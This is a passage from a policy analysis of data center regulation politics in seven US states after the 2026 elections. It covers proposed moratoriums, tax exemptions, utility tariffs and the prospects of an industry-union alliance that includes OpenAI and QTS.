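Texas law doesn't clearly allow a governor to stop permits without other officials. Abbott did it by writing to agencies run by people he had appointed. Those commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, and Hinojosa can't dismiss them. She can choose which of them chairs each commission and fill vacant seats, but the state Senate has to confirm her appointees by a two-thirds vote. If the commissioners ignore her, she may have no quick way to impose a pause. If they comply, a developer could sue, and a court would have to decide whether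 a governor has this power, a question nobody pressed during Abbott's short halt.

Hinojosa has more power over legislation. The Texas legislature generally can't pass bills in the first 60 days of a session unless the governor declares the subject an emergency, so she could bring data centers to a vote weeks before most other issues. She can also veto a weak bill and call lawmakers back for a special session. But a new law takes effect immediately only if two-thirds of each chamber votes for it. Otherwise it would take effect around the end of August, and a pause lasting until then would run about seven months.

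Republican senators have already filed major bills of their own. Charles Perry, who chairs the Senate's water committee, filed Senate Bill 338 on 14 November with 15 joint authors, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026). The announcement calls them bipartisan, although 14 of the 15 are Republicans. With Perry, they make up a majority of 16 in the 31-member Senate, but under the Senate's recent rules the bill would need 18 votes to reach the floor.

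Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee and is one of Perry's joint authors, filed a separate bill to repeal the sales tax exemption. She called the growing loss of revenue "unsustainable", according to KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026). The table compares these bills with the laws Hinojosa says she wants.

| Subject | What Hinojosa wants | What the Republican bills would do |
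|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Companies prove that households won't pay more, including hidden costs | Nothing announced |
| Water | Contracts become unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply | Require closed-loop cooling, something equally efficient, or sources such as brackish water |
| Tax breaks | End all subsidies | Repeal the state sales tax exemption and cap local abatements at 50% of a facility's market value |
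| Neighbors | A say in "if and how" data centers come | Let the utility commission set rules on noise, light and buffer zones |
| Secrecy | No non-disclosure agreements | Make operators report their water use every year |
| Labor | Skilled, licensed union workers | Nothing announced |

The two sides agree on enough to make new rules very likely. Perry's bill would deny a grid connection, some state approvals and local tax abatements to data centers that don't comply, making it much stronger than a pledge. The largest companies could accept it fairly easily. Perry said many operators already follow the practices it requires. The utility commission testified that evaporative cooling uses about 3.8 times as much water as a closed loop.

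Electricity costs are a notable omission, since the alliance's members have promised the most on that subject. A bill on costs could still follow, because the utility commission plans to ask lawmakers for wider powers over data centers, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The 2025 law already makes customers of 75 MW or more pay for connection studies and disclose duplicate requests, and newer customers of that size must cut their use during grid emergencies.

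The alliance may have its best chance of agreement with Hinojosa on labor. A Republican Senate majority is unlikely to give her a requirement for union workers, but OpenAI and QTS could promise to use them in binding project agreements, which would also give the alliance's unions more work in Texas. Hinojosa and the alliance would find it much harder to agree on local consent. She and SMART's president have both used the phrase "a seat at the table", but he meant that communities should have a say in how companies build, and she wants Texans to decide whether they build at all.

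Hinojosa was once less critical. The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor's Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate* reports that in 2023, as a state representative, she voted for a bill that would have widened the tax exemption. The bill passed the House but died in the Senate. Although she now has a very public promise to keep, the vote suggests she might accept data centers on better terms.

The other new officeholders make the alliance's work harder. Sarah Eckhardt, a Democrat, will be comptroller, the official who registers data centers for the exemption and audits them. She could speed up the audits without a new law. The incoming agriculture commissioner is also a Democrat and a vocal supporter of communities fighting data centers, according to Ruddock, although that office doesn't approve data centers.

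The industry's strongest argument in Austin is probably local revenue. Data centers will pay $5.1 billion a year in local taxes by 2028 while keeping billions more in tax breaks, according to a study Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*. Most local taxes go to school districts, counties and cities, while the state loses the revenue from its sales tax exemption, so a rural representative can want a data center's property taxes and still vote to end the exemption. Repeal would be expensive for OpenAI's partners, who have to fill several Texas campuses with chips.

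Texas counties are testing their own powers too. In May 2026, Hill County, south of Fort Worth, adopted a one-year moratorium, apparently the first in the state (Insurance Journal, 2026). Because Texas counties generally can't zone land, a developer would have a good chance of overturning it in court. The legislature could settle the matter by granting counties that power or ruling it out. Before the election, House leaders had told members to find ways to "streamline regulations" while letting communities manage growth, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. That instruction would suit the alliance, but the November results make it harder to follow.

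### Georgia

Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat and former mayor of Atlanta, has called for a pause on data center construction in Georgia. She will succeed Brian Kemp, who in 2024 vetoed a two-year suspension of new tax exemptions for data centers. A Republican-controlled legislature had passed that bill, so a similar one could well become law under a governor who wants to sign it.

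A statewide pause would be harder. Democrats introduced a moratorium bill in early 2026, but it didn't pass. Without a new law, Bottoms could try to have the state's environmental agency hold back air and water permits, as Hochul did in New York. A Georgia court might not accept that, and projects that already have their permits would probably continue. Many counties are acting on their own, including Coweta and DeKalb in the Atlanta area, which adopted moratoriums in 2025.

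The more immediate change is at the Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities and has five elected members. Democrats flipped two seats in 2025 after campaigns about rising power bills. In November 2026 they held both and won a third, which gives them control for the first time since 1996, Ruddock reports.

The commission decides which power plants Georgia Power may charge its customers for, though it can't ban data centers. The old commission limited the new one's options by approving almost 10 gigawatts of new capacity in December 2025, mostly to serve data centers, after it had already agreed to freeze the utility's base rates through 2028. The new majority can't easily cancel plants under construction, but it can be stricter about later requests and about Georgia Power's contracts with new customers above 100 MW, for which the commission approved special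 terms in January 2025.

OpenAI has the most at stake in Georgia because of its project in Effingham County. The site's industrial zoning and the contract with Georgia Power leave it less exposed to decisions by local boards and the commission. It has less protection against a statewide pause, especially if it still needs state permits for later buildings. QTS is in a better position in Fayette County, where it already has a large campus.

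Bottoms might accept a bill that didn't include a pause if it required minimum payments for power and ended new tax exemptions. The alliance's companies have accepted minimum payments in principle, but they haven't offered to give up the exemption, which Georgia's legislature has already voted to suspend.

### Ohio

Ohio is the only one of the seven states where voters could impose a ban without the governor or the legislature. Organizers began gathering signatures in 2026 for a constitutional amendment to prohibit data centers above 25 MW, but it didn't reach the November ballot. An amendment needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or roughly 400,000, including a minimum share from half of the state's 88 counties. Petitions for the November 2027 ballot are due around the end of June.

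Gathering that many signatures usually takes money or a great many volunteers. Opponents showed in November that they have plenty of volunteers, at least in the 21 places that voted on local measures, and most Ohioans in Bowling Green's October poll favored a temporary statewide ban. A permanent 25 MW limit is much more severe, and the industry and the unions would spend heavily to defeat it. But if it passed, it would override any agreement between the alliance and lawmakers, who can't change the constitution without another public vote.

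That possibility should make the alliance's companies more willing to accept a strict law in the spring. It might also persuade legislators who dislike regulation to support one, because voters who consider the law adequate could have much less reason to sign a petition.

Ohio Governor Mike DeWine, who vetoed a 2025 budget provision barring new sales tax exemptions for data centers, is term-limited and leaves office in January 2027. Lawmakers must pass the next two-year budget by the end of that June and can easily add the same provision again. His successor would then have to decide whether to veto it, a few months after an election in which data centers did badly almost everywhere in the state.

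AEP Ohio's tariff has some of the strictest electricity terms in the country, but it covers only that utility's territory. A statewide version would be a logical bill for the alliance to support. House Bill 15, which DeWine signed in 2025, made it easier for large users to supply their own power by building plants that serve a single site.

SB Energy needs that kind of flexibility for the power plant it plans at OpenAI's Pike County campus. Large power plants and transmission lines in Ohio normally need a certificate from the state's Power Siting Board, and several board members run agencies under the governor. So even without a moratorium, the next governor will have some influence over how fast the alliance's largest project grows. QTS also has a campus in New Albany, near Columbus, where alliance members face a more crowded grid.

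The alliance has done more groundwork in Ohio, including the poll it released at its launch, than in most of its states. It hasn't said which statewide rules it would accept there.

### Pennsylvania

Seven months before the alliance existed, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro proposed a similar bargain. He had celebrated Amazon's $20 billion investment in June 2025. In his February 2026 budget address, he said developers who wanted the state's full support should bring or pay for their own power, be open with communities, hire local workers and conserve water. In return, the state would offer faster permits and access to tax credits.

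Shapiro's August 2026 order tightened the state's rules, which he described as the strictest in the nation. It was a smaller reversal than Abbott's, since Shapiro had been adding conditions for months and didn't stop approvals, though Nichols treats the two as similar. The order can direct the state environmental agency, which issues air and water permits, but it can't direct the independent utility commission or change a tax credit, so both Shapiro and the alliance have a reason to go to the legislature.

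Pennsylvania's towns also have less power to stop a data center than towns in most states. The state supreme court ruled in 2001, in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam*, that the state's planning law doesn't let municipalities impose a moratorium on development. Pennsylvania courts require each municipality to allow every lawful type of land use somewhere within its borders, so a town that bans data centers outright is likely to lose a lawsuit. A town can still confine them to certain districts and set conditions on noise, height and distance from homes.

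A rule that lets towns regulate data centers but not refuse them protects developers, but it also leads angry residents to take their complaints to state legislators, who may then want to change the law. The alliance could end up defending the rule, which would be awkward for a group that wants to be a partner to local officials.

Blackstone has the clearest interest in Pennsylvania. In July 2025 it said it would invest more than $25 billion in data centers and energy in the state, with QTS developing the data centers. It also formed a venture with the utility PPL to build gas plants for data centers. A rule that makes developers bring their own power would suit Blackstone better than it would suit many of its competitors, because Blackstone could sell that power as well as use it.

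In November 2025, Pennsylvania's utility commission proposed a model tariff for large users, with minimum payments and collateral much like Ohio's, but utilities wouldn't have to adopt it. The alliance could ask lawmakers to make such terms mandatory, which would require everyone to do what its members have already promised. PJM's auction prices would still affect household bills, though, and Shapiro has campaigned hard against increases in those prices, so he would need more than a tariff to claim that he had solved the problem.

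### Iowa

Iowa already has a coalition much like the alliance. Growing Iowa's Economy launched on 3 August 2026, eight weeks before the alliance did. Its 31 initial members are mostly local unions and union councils, along with the utility Alliant Energy, a construction company and three local business groups, according to the Ames Regional Economic Alliance's *Iowa Labor, Economic Development, Business, and Policy Leaders Join Together* (2026).

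Four of the alliance's five unions have Iowa branches in the group, and the IBEW accounts for six of its 31 members. None of the alliance's four companies belongs to it. No public document connects the two coalitions, but the same unions could easily work through both. An Iowa state senator would probably rather hear from a plumbers' union local in Des Moines than from a national group with an office in Washington.

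The Iowa coalition has also said more about what it would accept. In its principles, it says data center operators should pay for the energy they use and for "any necessary upgrades to our energy grid". It supports continued review by the Iowa Utilities Commission and says new projects should limit their effects on neighbors. The principles contain no numbers. They don't limit water use or specify how long a data center must keep paying for a power line if it closes early.

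Alliant's membership complicates the promise on costs, because a utility can profit from new data centers even when its other customers don't benefit. Alliant also supplies QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, the main project in Iowa by one of the alliance's backers. Regulators would have to check that the contracts there protect other customers, since both parties want the project to go ahead.

The coalition claims that a large data center creates an average of 1,000 to 4,500 jobs and that the biggest create up to 7,000 construction jobs. The announcement doesn't separate temporary from permanent jobs in the first figure. The coalition's argument about property tax revenue is stronger. John Hall of the Marshalltown chamber of commerce said smaller communities "are the ones fighting hardest to keep the tax base strong", and people in many Iowa towns with shrinking populations would recognize the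 problem.

Iowa's legislature has been willing to change the terms for data centers without stopping construction, as when it limited their sales tax exemption in 2025. A law requiring utilities to charge large customers minimum payments would fit that pattern, and the coalition's members would find it hard to object given the coalition's own principles. Any such bill would go to a new governor, because Kim Reynolds chose not to run again.

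### Indiana and South Carolina

Indiana offers the best evidence that large technology companies will agree to binding terms. In February 2025 the state's utility commission approved a settlement for new Indiana Michigan Power customers that use at least 70 MW at one site. These customers must commit to 12 years of service after a ramp-up period and pay for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition and the state's consumer advocate all signed the settlement. The same companies opposed a somewhat stricter version from AEP Ohio in the neighboring state, even though the two utilities have the same parent company.

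So terms like these wouldn't be new in Indiana if the alliance offered them there. It could ask lawmakers to extend them to the state's other utilities. Some of the state's largest campuses, such as Amazon's near New Carlisle, belong to companies outside the alliance, so its members would have little reason to object to strict rules for everyone.

The harder disputes in Indiana are local. In September 2025, Google withdrew its plan for a campus on the southeast side of Indianapolis when it was about to lose a council vote. Marshall and several other counties have adopted moratoriums. Better electricity terms wouldn't have changed many votes in those places, because residents were also worried about farmland, water and noise. State lawmakers could limit the counties' power over zoning, but rural Republicans would have to vote against their own county officials. Governor Braun's term runs until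 January 2029, so he has more time than the other governors to wait for the dispute to settle.

The state's tax break of up to 50 years is another obvious target. Lawmakers write a new two-year budget in 2027, and they could shorten the exemption for new projects, as Iowa did, without affecting companies that already have it.

People in South Carolina are especially sensitive about paying for power plants. Two utilities abandoned a pair of unfinished nuclear reactors at the V.C. Summer site in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and their customers have been paying for them ever since. Voters there already know what happens when a utility builds for demand that never comes, so anyone who promises that a data center will cover its costs has to overcome that history.

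South Carolina lawmakers introduced a moratorium bill in 2026, but it died with the session. Nancy Mace supports a pause, Annie Andrews won election to the US Senate, and a new governor will replace Henry McMaster, but a statewide ban would still have to pass the state Senate. That chamber wasn't on the ballot in November and will have a large Republican majority until after the 2028 election.

South Carolina's legislature is more likely to argue about who pays for new plants. A 2025 energy law helped Dominion Energy and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper plan a large gas plant together, partly because the utilities expected more demand from industry. Lawmakers could require data centers to sign long contracts before utilities build for them. County councils will keep deciding where the buildings go, and some of those disputes have little to do with electricity. A proposed campus near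 the ACE Basin, a large protected estuary south of Charleston, drew opposition because it might harm wetlands and rural land.

QTS, a member of the alliance, is building a campus in York County, South Carolina, just south of Charlotte. The alliance included Indiana and South Carolina among its first seven states but hasn't announced a specific campaign in either.

### Where a ban is possible and where the offer could work

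A temporary halt is most likely in Texas, because Hinojosa has promised one and Abbott has shown how to do it through state agencies. It would probably be short if lawmakers passed a serious bill by May. Georgia's governor-elect also wants a pause, but she has a weaker precedent, and there is no sign yet of enough votes in the legislature. Ohio is less likely to get a ban in early 2027, though one adopted by petition would be much harder to undo than a governor's order.

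Tighter rules are more likely than a ban in Pennsylvania, Iowa, Indiana and South Carolina. Texas will probably tighten its rules too, with or without a pause, since a majority of its Senate has signed on to Perry's bill. Tax breaks are at risk in several of these states, and the alliance has said nothing about them. Legislators can cut an exemption without stopping any projects and spend the money on something voters like. Losing the tax breaks may cost the alliance's companies more than a one-year moratorium would.

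The most willing partners for the alliance's offer are in Iowa, where a similar coalition is already at work, and in Pennsylvania, where Shapiro proposed much the same exchange. Indiana's regulators have shown they can reach a deal. But OpenAI's three largest sites in the alliance's states are in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where a halt is a more serious possibility and where officials or voters want more than lower electricity bills. In those states the alliance will need to offer terms that require its members to give something up, and to do so early, since Perry and Huffman filed their bills in Texas two months before the session opens.
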